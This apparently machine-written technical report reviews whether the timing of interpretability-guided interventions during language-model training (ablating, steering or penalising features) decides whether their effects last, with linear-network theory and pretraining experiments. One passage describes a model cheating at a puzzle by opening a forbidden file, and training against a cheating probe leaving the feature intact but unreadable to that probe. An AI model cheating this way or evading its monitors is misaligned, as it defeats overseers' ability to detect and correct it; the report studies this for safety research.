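# Does the timing of interpretability-guided interventions during training determine whether they last?

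## What it means to intervene on features during training, and for the change to last

A language model represents many properties of its input, and of its own behaviour, in the numbers it computes internally. Researchers can locate some of these properties, called features, well enough to intervene on them during training, by removing a feature, adding it, or penalising the model for relying on it. This report examines whether the timing of an intervention determines if the change in behaviour survives later training. Timing matters in several experiments, but no single stage is best for every behaviour. Few studies have directly varied the timing of these interventions, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on related questions.

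### How a language model trains

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. It reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A quantity called the loss measures how poor the prediction was. Gradient descent then works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers it:

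θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is the weights, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Training repeats this update many times on new text.

Developers usually train a language model in stages. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) describes these as pretraining on a massive body of general text, often midtraining on curated data, and then post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions and avoid harmful outputs. The stages differ greatly in size. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents an openly released model family whose pretraining covers up to 5.9 trillion tokens and whose midtraining covers 100 billion. For the larger of the two model sizes, everything up to the start of post-training took about 47 days, and post-training took about nine.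 The word "early" is therefore imprecise, since even one per cent of that pretraining run is 59 billion tokens, more than half of the midtraining stage.

The learning rate also changes during training, according to a learning-rate schedule. In a common schedule, the rate warms up from zero, stays constant for most of the run, and decays near the end. In the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026), for example, the rate climbs to 0.0001 over the first 2,000 steps, stays there for the rest of the first stage, and falls to a tenth of that during midtraining. All else equal, the same gradient moves the weights a tenth as far at the end of midtraining as it did while the rate was constant.

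### Features, directions and probes

For each token, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers called an activation, which we can treat as a vector z in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many features correspond, at least roughly, to a direction in this space. The more strongly a feature is present, the further z extends along that feature's direction.

A common way to find the direction is to compare average activations. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, did this for persona vectors, which are directions that track character traits such as sycophancy. They prompted a model to write answers that showed a trait and answers that showed its opposite. They discarded answers that a second model judged incoherent or out of character, averaged the activations over the remaining answers in each group, and subtracted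 one average from the other.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from the activations without altering them. The simplest kind computes ⟨z, v⟩ + b, where the inner product ⟨z, v⟩ measures how far z extends along the direction v, and b is a constant. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that the direction that detects a feature best is not necessarily the best one to intervene on. They trained a bird classifier on photographs in which the background perfectly predicted the type of bird, and penalised it for using the background. Accuracy on the group of images it classified worst reached about 90% with a difference-of-averages direction, but only about 80% with a direction taken from a trained probe.

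### Removing, adding and penalising a feature

Ablation removes the feature by projecting out its direction. If v has length 1, the new activation is

z′ = z − ⟨z, v⟩ v

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead. Moskvoretskii and colleagues scale the addition to the typical length μ of activations at that layer, so that the coefficient c means the same thing in different checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different points in training):

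z′ = z + c μ v / ‖v‖

In a toy example, the activation is z = (3, 4) and the feature lies along the first coordinate, v = (1, 0). Ablating the feature gives (0, 4), and steering with c = 0.5 and μ = 5 gives (5.5, 4). Both leave the second coordinate unchanged, which is the attraction of working with directions. Features in a real model are seldom separated this cleanly.

According to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), if ablating a feature removes a behaviour, the feature was necessary for it under the tested conditions, and if steering with a feature produces a behaviour, the feature was sufficient for it in that context. Neither result rules out that another feature would produce the same behaviour in other contexts, which matters once the weights are free to change.

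A penalty on reliance leaves the feature in place but discourages the model from using it. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times the average of ν², where ν measures how much the output depends on the feature (in the simplest version, the slope of the output along v) and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fel and colleagues distinguish reliance from expression, which is how much of a feature shows up in the activations or outputs. A program that screens résumés may represent the applicant's gender, as long as the score doesn't depend on it. A chatbot, by contrast, must rely on recognising harm to refuse a harmful request, without producing anything harmful itself.

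### Acting on a finished model and acting on its training

Developers can ablate or steer a finished model each time it answers a user, but this cannot produce a lasting change, because the weights stay the same and the old behaviour returns as soon as the operation is switched off. Even within a single pass through the network, the effect may depend on the intervention staying in place for most of the layers. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one, keeping whatever the layers in between had computed. In all fourteen cases, the task-specific effect vanished unless the subtraction came late in the network, at the earliest around block 22 in a Qwen model and block 18 in a Llama model.

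During training, by contrast, gradient descent adjusts the weights to the altered activations, and the weights keep what they learned after the intervention stops. Some methods use this, such as preventative steering, which adds an unwanted trait's direction during fine-tuning so that the weights need not learn the trait. But the weights can also learn to work around the intervention. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, trained models while steering them with a refusal direction, and found that the same direction had less effect on those models afterwards. They suggest that if the data teach the opposite of what the steering promotes, training rewards any way of getting around the steering. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay by Goodfire, a company that develops these methods, similarly argues that projecting out a concept's direction "will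 eventually fail" if the data call for that concept, because the model finds another way to express it.

People disagree about which stage of training is best for intervening. hisku's personal essay *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability* argues informally for starting early, because representations depend on the path that training takes. It compares this to growing a bonsai into shape, which is easier than pruning a mature tree, but offers no experiment to support the comparison. Goodfire expects most of the initial benefit in post-training, because by then the model's features have mostly formed and can be targeted. Fel and colleagues also favour fine-tuning over pretraining, based on a simplified mathematical model in which a removed feature grows back if training runs long enough. These views are partly compatible, since an early change might in principle go deeper but be impractical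 if nobody can identify the feature at that point.

### Four tests of whether a change lasts

A durable change is one that remains after the intervention ends and training continues. Studies check this in quite different ways, and some stop short of it. From weakest to strongest, the tests are:

1. Researchers lift the intervention, training ends, and they examine the model as it stands.
2. Researchers lift the intervention and training continues on the same data.
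3. The model undergoes benign fine-tuning: further training on harmless data, with no intention of undoing anything.
4. Someone deliberately retrains the behaviour, using examples chosen to bring it back.

If a change is still present when training ends, it is stored in the model's weights, unlike the effect of inference-time steering, but it has not yet been tested against further training. Continued training on the same data does test it, because that data still contains whatever taught the model the original behaviour. Benign fine-tuning resembles what happens when a customer adapts a released model. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, ran this test on models with 1.7 billion weights, using one pass through a set of school mathematics problems. Deliberately retraining the behaviour is hard to interpret without a comparison.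 If the behaviour returns after 50 steps, we also need to know how many steps it would take to teach it to a model that had never learned it.

The ranking is only rough, because the length and learning rate of the later training matter as much as the type of test. One pass through a set of maths problems may change a model far less than a trillion more tokens of the data that produced the behaviour, so an intervention's effect could survive benign fine-tuning but not continued training. Fel and colleagues point out that an intervention that looks harmless over a short run may stop its monitor from working over a longer one, and they leave the effect of training duration to future work.

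What researchers measure after training also matters. In one of Fel and colleagues' experiments, a language model could cheat at a number puzzle by opening a forbidden file, and training penalised a probe's score for cheating. When the gradient passed through the probe, the model stopped cheating, but the original probe's accuracy at spotting forbidden file access in held-out transcripts fell from 0.98 to 0.57. A new probe, fitted to the trained model, scored 0.97 to 0.98. The feature was still there, but in a form the original probe could no longer read. A probe's failure to detect a feature is therefore poor evidence that the feature has gone. A feature that remains readable doesn't show that the behaviour persists either, so researchers need to test the behaviour itself before claiming that a change in it lasts.

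### What else changes when the timing changes

Suppose a training run lasts 100 steps. The learning rate rises to its full value over the first 10 steps, stays there until step 80, and falls to zero by step 100. In each of three such runs, researchers ablate a feature for a different 20-step period and test the model at step 100. In the comparison below, a step at the full learning rate counts as 1 and a step at half that rate counts as 0.5.

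| Intervention | Steps of intervention | Weighted by learning rate | Steps left afterwards | Weighted by learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (steps 1–20) | 20 | 15.5 | 80 | 69.5 |
| Middle (steps 41–60) | 20 | 20 | 40 | 29.5 |
| Late (steps 81–100) | 20 | 9.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the late run shows the largest change, that may only be because no training followed the ablation. It has passed only the weakest of the four tests, while the early run has been through 80 steps of continued training. If the middle run shows a larger change than the early one, the network may have been easier to change halfway through, or the higher learning rate may have delivered a larger effective dose. And if the researchers leave the ablation on until the end instead of stopping after 20 steps, the dose also varies with the onset, from 100 steps in the early run to 60 in the middle run and 20 in the late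 run.

Sam and colleagues' experiment has this second form. They introduced safety-oriented changes to the training data after 0%, 20% or 60% of a run of 600 billion tokens, so the altered mixture ran for 600, 480 or 240 billion tokens. They acknowledge that starting earlier also meant more intervention data, but reply that more of it did not consistently make the models safer. This rules out the simplest explanation by dose. However, the models that started later had first trained on more text containing only safe material, so a best result at an intermediate start time could reflect the balance between the amounts of the two kinds of data.

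There is evidence for the other confounds, but it comes from data-level interventions, which change what a model trains on rather than its activations. For the learning rate, *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability* (2026) cites pretraining experiments in which deliberately ordering the data beat random shuffling at a constant rate, but the advantage shrank when the rate decayed as usual. It concludes that studies reporting an effect of order should also report their learning-rate schedule. Similarly, in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), raising the share of curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best benchmark score when the learning rate had been constant until then, but slightly lowered the score when the rate had been declining gradually.

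The data a model sees last does not always have the most effect on it. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) measured how well finished models fitted each batch of their own training data, in the order they had seen it. When the learning rate fell in sudden steps, the best-fitted batches could come well before the end of training. Their position depended on a timescale set jointly by the learning rate, weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights) and batch size.

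The learning-rate schedule can also affect what later training does to a model. Yano and colleagues pretrained models with 8 billion weights under several schedules and then fine-tuned them. The model whose learning rate never decayed had the worst loss after pretraining but scored 1.1 points above the best of the others after fine-tuning. They attribute this to greater adaptability. They did not test whether a more adaptable model would also lose an earlier intervention more easily. Still, a study that compares interventions before and after the decay will mix the effect of timing with the effect of the decay.

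A better design would branch copies from several checkpoints of one run, apply the same 20 steps of intervention to each at the same learning rate, and then train every copy for the same number of steps. With 40 further steps each, the copies from the example above would still differ in total training, ending at steps 60, 100 and 140. Each copy therefore needs its own control, branched at the same step and trained for just as long without the intervention. If the gap between copy and control still depended on the starting point, we could reasonably speak of a critical period, a window in which a temporary disturbance has lasting effects that it would not have later.

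## Theory: what gradient descent does after a useful feature is removed

For one simple case, theory can predict how much of an intervention survives a given amount of further training. Fel and colleagues ablate an unwanted feature that a small linear network has already learned to use, then work out what gradient descent does next. The feature starts to return at the first training step. How much of it returns depends on how long training continues and on whether other features can partly replace it.

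### A linear network with one feature removed

The network's input x has two parts: a set of legitimate features c, and one unwanted feature u. Both help to predict the target y. In the résumé-screening program, c might hold qualifications and years of experience, and u the applicant's gender, which helps to predict past hiring decisions if those decisions were biased. A first layer of weights W turns the input into activations, and a second layer w, the readout, turns the activations into a prediction ŷ:

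z = Wx,  ŷ = wᵀz

Because the network has no nonlinearities, it reduces to one coefficient for each input. Let β be the coefficient on u that best predicts the training data, and let β̂ be the network's current coefficient on u, which measures how much the network relies on u. The network is fully trained before the intervention, so β̂ starts equal to β.

The intervention projects out the directions in which z encodes u. If the columns of A are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span those directions, the readout now receives Pz instead of z, where

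P = I − AAᵀ

and I is the identity matrix. With a single direction, this is the ablation formula given earlier. The projection stays fixed while both layers go on training on the same data.

This works only if u has directions of its own, which is not guaranteed. A two-layer linear network with a single output, trained from small random weights, ends up encoding everything along one direction, so ablating that direction would remove the legitimate features too. Fel and colleagues therefore start from a W that gives every input its own perpendicular direction, as a stand-in for what pretraining does to a real model.

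### Why the feature regrows at once

Let δ = ŷ − y be the error on one example, and let E[·] mean the average over the data. For a loss of half the squared error, gradient descent in very small steps changes the two layers at these rates:

dw/dt = −PW E[δx]

dW/dt = −(Pw) E[δx]ᵀ

Both rates contain P, which sets anything along the removed directions to zero, so neither layer changes along those directions and the original encoding of u stays exactly as it was. Switching the projection off would restore all of the original reliance at once, on top of whatever had regrown. To make the removal part of the weights, a developer would have to apply P to both layers, replacing W with PW and w with Pw. Training then follows the same equations even with the projection switched off, so the results below also apply to the second of the four tests, a one-off edit followed by more training on the same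 data.

The regrowth happens in the directions that remain. The column of W that multiplies u, which we can call k, changes at the rate

dk/dt = −(Pw) E[δu]

Both factors on the right are large from the start. Pw, the part of the readout that survives the ablation, cannot be small because the network reads the legitimate features through it. Before ablation, E[δu] is zero in a fully trained network, since the network would already have learned any pattern in the errors that u could explain. Ablation removes u's contribution from every prediction, so the errors become correlated with u and E[δu] becomes −β (with u scaled to have variance 1). The first step, at learning rate η, raises the reliance from zero to η‖Pw‖²β.

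For example, suppose the target is y = c + u, where c is the only legitimate feature and is independent of the removed feature u. The network stores each feature in its own activation, so z = (c, u) and w = (1, 1). Ablating the second activation leaves the prediction ŷ = c, with error −u. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 changes k from (0, 1) to (0.1, 1). The first activation becomes c + 0.1u, so the network regains a tenth of its original reliance on u, now through the same activation as c.

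The rate of regrowth does not depend on k itself. If it did, regrowth would start slowly, like learning in deep linear networks trained from scratch, which go through long plateaus before improving rapidly. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (2013) analyses this pattern. After an ablation there is no plateau, because a working readout is already in place. The precision of the ablation mainly changes the level from which regrowth starts and barely affects its speed, so a more precise ablation doesn't help much.

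Language models can recover in a similar way. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, to find and label names in text. They then zeroed the half of its neurons most associated with place names. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of names it finds with the share of its labels that are right, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915. The original fine-tuning took three passes, so the recovery may come more from ordinary learning than from remnants of the old encoding.

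Conversely, when a feature is reliably available in one place, training can erode its encodings elsewhere. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) fine-tuned a model with 3.8 billion weights so that 16 of its 3,072 activation dimensions signalled whether a text called for certain topics, such as dogs or programming. Probes restricted to the other dimensions then identified those topics with 71.9% accuracy on average, compared with 82.3% for probes on the whole original model. Accuracy on a topic without a dedicated signal fell by only 1.6 points. Concentrating a feature in a known place might make it easier to ablate cleanly, but according to the equation for k, it would do little to slow the regrowth.

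### Regrowth in a small nonlinear network

A language model is a stack of blocks, each of which adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. Fel and colleagues show that an ablation at one point in the stream gives every earlier block a gradient that favours writing the feature back in. Only the output weights of the last block before the ablation stay fixed along the removed direction. Later blocks can write to that direction again because the ablation acts at a single point, and attention can also bring the feature in from another token. A real model therefore has more ways to recover the feature than the linear network does.

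They tested this on a small residual network with six legitimate features and one unwanted one, all independent of each other, and one nonlinear block on each side of the ablation. The network trained for 10,000 steps before the ablation and 6,000 after it, with five random seeds. The best possible accuracy on the task was 79.2%, or 60.8% without the unwanted feature. With the projection fixed, a linear probe could read the feature perfectly again within 100 steps of the ablation, which is 1% of the training that preceded it. The network also recovered to the best possible accuracy.

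The result also depended on which direction was projected out. When Fel and colleagues projected out the direction of a probe fitted to detect the feature, a linear probe could still read the feature perfectly and accuracy stayed at 79%, so the network had no lost feature to relearn. As with the bird classifier, projecting out the direction in which the activations shift, on average, as the feature changes did work.

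Ablating the regrown feature reduces accuracy more than ablating the original. In the first 1,000 steps, a fresh ablation cut accuracy to between 42% and 56%, worse than doing without the feature. The regrown feature lies along the direction through which the readout receives the legitimate features, so removing it damages them too. It slowly separates from them with further training, and over the last 2,000 steps accuracy after a fresh ablation was 57% to 60%.

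In this experiment, the direction was recomputed every 20 steps so that the ablation would follow the feature as it moved. Such frequent refitting can leave the network still using the feature in a form that linear probes miss. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a forum post broadly in favour of such research, raises a similar worry about regularly retraining a probe during training, though its author suspects that retraining would also make the intervention more effective.

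Fel and colleagues propose checking the network's behaviour instead, by applying a fresh ablation, measuring accuracy immediately, and comparing it with the best accuracy possible without the feature. In the runs with frequent refitting, this measured accuracy was 79% over the last 2,000 steps, far above the 60.8% possible without the feature, so the network was still using it. The check is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody knows exactly how well the model could do without the feature. Developers would have to estimate that, perhaps with test cases in which the feature points to the wrong answer.

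### How much survives a short run

Legitimate features can often partly substitute for the unwanted one, a possibility the analysis so far has excluded. For example, if users are usually right, a model that favours answers agreeing with the user could rely more on whether an answer is correct. Suppose some combination of the legitimate features has correlation ρ with u. After the ablation, the network can reduce its loss either by regrowing u or by putting more weight on that combination.

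Let p be the gap between the network's coefficient on the legitimate combination and its best value, and q the same gap for u. If both coefficients adjust at the same speed μ, then

dp/dt = −μ(p + ρq)

dq/dt = −μ(ρp + q)

Adding and subtracting these equations separates them:

d(p + q)/dt = −μ(1 + ρ)(p + q)

d(p − q)/dt = −μ(1 − ρ)(p − q)

The sum of the gaps shrinks at the fast rate μ(1 + ρ), and their difference at the slow rate μ(1 − ρ). Just after the ablation the legitimate coefficient is still right, so p = 0, and the coefficient on u is zero, so q = −β. Solving from that starting point gives the share of the original reliance that has returned by time t:

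β̂/β = 1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)t) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)t))

It also gives the extra weight on the legitimate combination:

p = ½β(e^(−μ(1−ρ)t) − e^(−μ(1+ρ)t))

In the fast phase both coefficients rise, because either one makes up for much of the lost accuracy. In the slow phase weight moves back from the legitimate features to u, which contains some information that they lack. Fel and colleagues suggest stopping when the extra weight on the legitimate features peaks. Setting the derivative of p to zero gives

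t = (1/(2μρ)) ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ))

With ρ = 0.9 and μ = 1, the stopping time is ln(19)/1.8, or about 1.64. The two exponentials are 0.045 and 0.849, so the returned share is 1 − ½(0.894), or 55.3%. The fraction of the loss added by the ablation that remains at this time is (1 − ρ²)(1 − β̂/β)² = 0.19 × 0.1997, or 3.8%. The network has therefore recovered almost all of the performance it lost, with little more than half of its original reliance on the feature.

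For an uncorrelated feature, the share of reliance regained by time t is 1 − e^(−μt), and the remaining loss is the square of the share still missing. Reaching the same 3.8% therefore means regaining 80.5% of the reliance. This takes exactly as long as in the correlated case, so correlation lowers the regained reliance by about 25 percentage points for the same loss and training time. The table below extends the calculation to shorter and longer runs.

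| Time after ablation (μ = 1) | Added loss remaining, ρ = 0.9 | Reliance regained, ρ = 0.9 | Reliance regained, ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 18.7% | 33.1% | 39.3% |
| 1.64 | 3.8% | 55.3% | 80.5% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 69.7% | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.7% | 81.6% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 93.2% | over 99.9% |

Between times 1.64 and 20, the loss hardly changes while reliance rises from 55% to 93%. A developer watching only the loss curve would see little sign that the intervention was wearing off.

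The benefit shrinks quickly at lower correlations. With ρ = 0.5, stopping at the recommended time leaves 61.5% of the reliance and 11% of the added loss. At the same loss, an uncorrelated feature would have 66.7% of the reliance. Even as ρ approaches 1, the share of the reliance left at the stopping time never falls below half.

These figures are somewhat pessimistic because they assume equal speeds, which Fel and colleagues call essentially the worst case for early stopping. In their network, the legitimate coefficients initially adjust faster, at μ + 1 rather than μ. If the speeds stayed at 2 and 1, with ρ = 0.9, reliance at the peak would be about 40%, with 6.9% of the added loss remaining. There is no exact solution for the logistic loss used in classification, but their simulations show the same two phases.

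The correlation makes precise an argument in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent tends to make the easiest change that improves performance, so if the model can do well on the task only by breaking an intervention, the intervention must be very robust. If the model has an acceptable alternative, the intervention only has to be harder to break than the alternative is to adopt. In the linear network, though, this advantage is temporary, because the alternative performs slightly worse and training eventually corrects for the difference.

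A penalty on moving away from the ablated weights might make the advantage last. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares stopping gradient descent at time t with ridge regression, which trains to completion but penalises large coefficients with strength 1/t. It proves that the risk (expected error) of early stopping is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression. By analogy, the penalty should have a similar effect to stopping early, without requiring the developer to stop at the right moment.

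### Does this favour fine-tuning over pretraining?

Fel and colleagues prefer fine-tuning because of these two phases. A short fine-tuning run can end before the slow phase has had much effect, whereas training to convergence restores all of the original reliance.

This is sound advice about the length of training, but the equations have no term for the stage of training. They depend on t, the time the network trains after the ablation on data for which the feature is still useful. In ordinary training, t is roughly the number of remaining steps multiplied by the learning rate. The last column of the earlier table of early, middle and late interventions measures this quantity, so the model predicts that the late ablation would appear to last best. By the same reasoning, an ablation shortly before the end of pretraining could last as well as one made during fine-tuning if training stopped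 when pretraining ended, and a long enough fine-tuning run would undo either. Converting the stopping time into a number of tokens for a real model requires knowing μ, which depends on the readout weights.

Regrowth also depends on the data. If a later stage of training uses data that the feature does not help to predict, the optimal coefficient on u is zero, so the linear model predicts no lasting regrowth. A feature removed late in pretraining might then stay absent throughout post-training, even if post-training is long. This may not hold in other networks, since *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erased knowledge can re-emerge during fine-tuning on unrelated data, partly because it shared features with the knowledge that remained.

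The model also assumes that the network is fully trained before the ablation, so it doesn't cover interventions made while features are still forming, which could have different effects. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a two-layer network trained from scratch, in which a misleading but strongly predictive feature grows very quickly. When that feature is as predictive as possible, it suppresses learning of the real signal, and the network does not forget it later. Blocking such a feature early might allow the network to learn legitimate features that it would otherwise neglect. This benefit can't arise in Fel and colleagues' linear network, which has already learned all of its legitimate features.

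*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) takes the opposite view to Fel and colleagues, arguing that interpretability constraints work best while representations are forming and offer weaker guarantees in fine-tuning. However, its method builds the constraint permanently into the architecture by routing the model's predictions through labelled concepts. Both positions can be right, since a permanent constraint may work best from the beginning, while a temporary one may fade if too much training follows. Whether an early, temporary constraint has a lasting effect is a separate question, which requires experiments that remove the constraint partway through pretraining and continue training.

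## Experiments that suppress or promote internal structure at chosen points in pretraining

The closest experiment is in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), where Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suppressed one internal structure from the first step of pretraining, lifted the suppression at different steps, and continued training. Their model was BERT, a 2018 language model that fills in masked words rather than writing text. With about 110 million weights, it is tiny by current standards, and the structure concerns grammar rather than safety. The experiment remains the best direct evidence on timing because later work has extended other parts of it but not the comparison of when suppression was lifted.

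### A grammatical structure that forms suddenly

BERT, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, a network that passes information between words through attention heads. For each word, a head assigns the words in the text weights that add up to 1, and the word receives information from each in proportion to its weight. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "the dog chased a small cat", one head might link "small" to "cat", the noun it describes, while another links "cat" to the verb "chased". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

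To measure it, they pick the head that best identifies each type of relation and check whether its strongest attention link connects a word to its grammatical parent. The attachment score is the share of words for which it does. They measure grammatical ability separately with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence.

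In ordinary training, the loss drops steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score spikes at the start of this drop and then levels off, and the BLiMP score starts to rise rapidly shortly afterwards. All three runs, which differed only in their random seed, followed this sequence. The order suggests that the attention structure makes the grammatical ability possible, but a third change could have produced both.

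To find out, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the ordinary loss, L_MLM:

L = L_MLM + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ γ(i, j)

The second sum is over the words j that depend grammatically on word i. The score γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight from i to j in any head or layer, plus the largest from j to i. A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. A separate parser identified the grammatical relations in the training text, so the penalty could act before the model had formed the structure. This answers the objection that nobody can target a feature early in training because it cannot yet be found in the activations.

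### Lifting the suppression at different steps

The table compares ordinary training with three interventions. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks on which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned each model before testing it. Each cell gives two averages over three seeds, the first after 100,000 steps and the second after 300,000.

| Training | Loss (lower is better) | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
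| Ordinary | 1.77, then 1.55 | 0.74, then 0.75 | 0.74, then 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39, then 2.17 | 0.74, then 0.77 | 0.59, then 0.63 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02, then 1.76 | 0.67, then 0.62 | 0.69, then 0.73 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75, then 1.55 | 0.75, then 0.76 | 0.74, then 0.75 |

Permanently suppressing the structure kept BERT from acquiring much of its usual grammatical ability. Permanently promoting it lowered the loss early in training but gave the worst loss and GLUE score later. So BERT needs the structure for grammar, but forcing more of it makes the model worse at other things.

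When Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure, the loss dropped suddenly at an earlier point, about 6,000 steps, as the model learned a competing strategy. This strategy seems to rely on more distant context. The model first improved at predicting a masked word when it was given a long stretch of surrounding text, and its attention depended less on how close a word was. For a while, this model did better than the ordinary one.

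The effect of temporary suppression depended on when it ended relative to this transition. Lifting it at 3,000 steps, before the transition, made the grammatical structure form sooner than in ordinary training and its attachment score spike higher. Lifting it during the transition produced a worse model on every measure than lifting it earlier or later. When the suppression ended well after the transition, the attachment score never showed its usual spike. The model kept using the competing strategy, which made it somewhat worse, though not as much as lifting the suppression mid-transition did.

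The early release is worrying for a developer who wants to remove a feature, because a short suppression made the structure come back sooner and more strongly. The late release is more encouraging, because a temporary penalty kept the structure from forming even though the model continued training on data that normally produces it. This passes the second of the four tests of durability, continued training on the same data. In Fel and colleagues' linear network, by contrast, a useful feature began to return at once. But that network had learned the feature before it was removed, whereas BERT had never formed the structure.

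### How much of this is due to timing?

Suppression always began at the first step, so a later release also meant longer suppression. Duration alone can't explain why an intermediate release time was worst, since models released later were suppressed for even longer. But it could explain why long suppression blocked the structure. Separating the effects of timing and duration would require suppressions of equal length that start at different steps.

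Chen and colleagues controlled for how long each model trained after they lifted the suppression. When they tested each model 50,000 steps after that point, instead of at step 100,000, the overall pattern was the same.

The learning rate was another complication, because it was still rising during the first 10,000 steps. Weighted by learning rate, 3,000 steps of suppression equal only about 450 steps at the full rate, and the transition at 6,000 steps comes after the equivalent of about 1,800. A different warm-up would therefore probably shift the best and worst release times.

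The benefit of early release was small and did not last. At 100,000 steps, the loss was 1.75 instead of 1.77, a statistically significant difference. But Chen and colleagues had chosen the 3,000-step release because it gave the lowest loss at that point, which probably exaggerates its advantage. By 300,000 steps, the losses were the same and no significant difference in quality remained. The briefly suppressed model still behaved differently, as its word probabilities differed more from those of ordinary models than ordinary models differed from one another.

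The paper is inconsistent about whether this is a critical period. The main text says that a critical period ends when the model switches to the competing strategy. One appendix says that the term doesn't apply, because the model learns the suppressed behaviour as soon as suppression stops. Another says that the critical period does not persist in longer runs. Much of the disagreement comes from mixing short and long suppression. The model learns the structure promptly after a short suppression, but not after a long one. The 300,000-step comparison includes only the short suppression, so the block caused by long suppression might still wear off with more training.

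### Starting the suppression later

An experiment on image classifiers instead varied when the intervention began. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023) studied neurons that respond much more strongly to one category of image than to the others. In the early and middle layers of ResNet-50, a standard image network, these neurons become common during the first epoch (one pass through the training data) and then partly fade. Ablating them in the trained network does little harm, so it was unclear why they form.

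Ranadive and colleagues penalised this selectivity in the early and middle layers, starting at different epochs. A strong penalty from the beginning clearly reduced accuracy, but the same penalty starting at any epoch from 1 to 5 had almost no effect. In a 20-epoch run, starting one epoch later removes only a twentieth of the penalty, which is too little to explain the difference. The stage of training clearly mattered, and the important window was very short.

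But the harm was not permanent. Lifting the penalty after four epochs let the network recover its accuracy by epoch 20, whereas it never recovered in a 60-epoch run with the penalty left on. Selective neurons therefore help the network through its first epoch, but losing them temporarily only delays learning. This window doesn't qualify as a critical period because the effect doesn't last.

### Extensions to next-word prediction

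*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) applied a grammatical penalty similar to the one in the BERT experiment to two-layer versions of GPT-2, which predict the next word, as current assistants do. The penalty again reduced both the attachment score and the BLiMP score, so the link between attention structure and grammar also holds in this type of model. But the penalty stayed on for the whole run of 10 billion tokens, so the experiment did not test what happens after the penalty is removed.

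Aoyama and Wilcox mainly studied how well a model's word probabilities predict how long people take to read each word. This fit normally peaks at about the time the specialised heads form, then levels off or declines. In ordinary models, ablating some of these heads strongly affected the fit, but the results were mixed. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, a head's degree of specialisation did not significantly predict how ablating it would change the fit. Penalising the grammatical structure throughout training, by contrast, tended to leave the fit better at the end. They suggest that forming these heads changes how the model learns afterwards. If so, removing a structure after it has formed would not undo all of its effects. The evidence is modest, because the fit still declined in many of the penalised models and the results varied between collections of reading data.

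They also found that the heads formed after roughly 64 million tokens in their small GPT-2 models, but after about 2 billion in Pythia, a family of larger open models. The timing depended on the number of weight updates as well as tokens, so changing the batch size shifted it. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) notes a similar effect of batch size for another kind of attention head. A release time of 3,000 steps therefore means little outside Chen and colleagues' training setup, and developers would need to time an intervention by what the model has already learned.

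### Structures that depend on one another

A structure can also fail to form because something it depends on is missing. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied such dependencies in a two-layer transformer. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what came after it, so if a text mentions "Marie Curie" and later "Marie", it raises the probability of "Curie".

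Their network saw two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. It then saw a third image, of the same character as one of the first two, and had to give the matching label. The labels were assigned at random in every sequence, so the network could solve the task only by looking back at the earlier pairs. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, then improved suddenly as induction heads formed.

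Singh and colleagues investigated this jump by clamping, which means setting chosen activations to fixed or ideal values at every training step while the rest of the network learns as usual. By supplying one part of the circuit in finished form, they could see how fast the others developed. They found three parts that have to work together:

- a first-layer head that passes each image's content on to the label that follows it;
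- a matching step, which uses this content to find the label whose image matches the current one;
- a copying step, which sends that label to the output.

The sudden improvement took about 200,000 training steps with nothing clamped, about 75,000 with the first-layer part supplied, and about 50,000 with the copying step supplied. Supplying everything except the copying step, or everything except the matching step, largely removed the jump, and the loss fell more smoothly.

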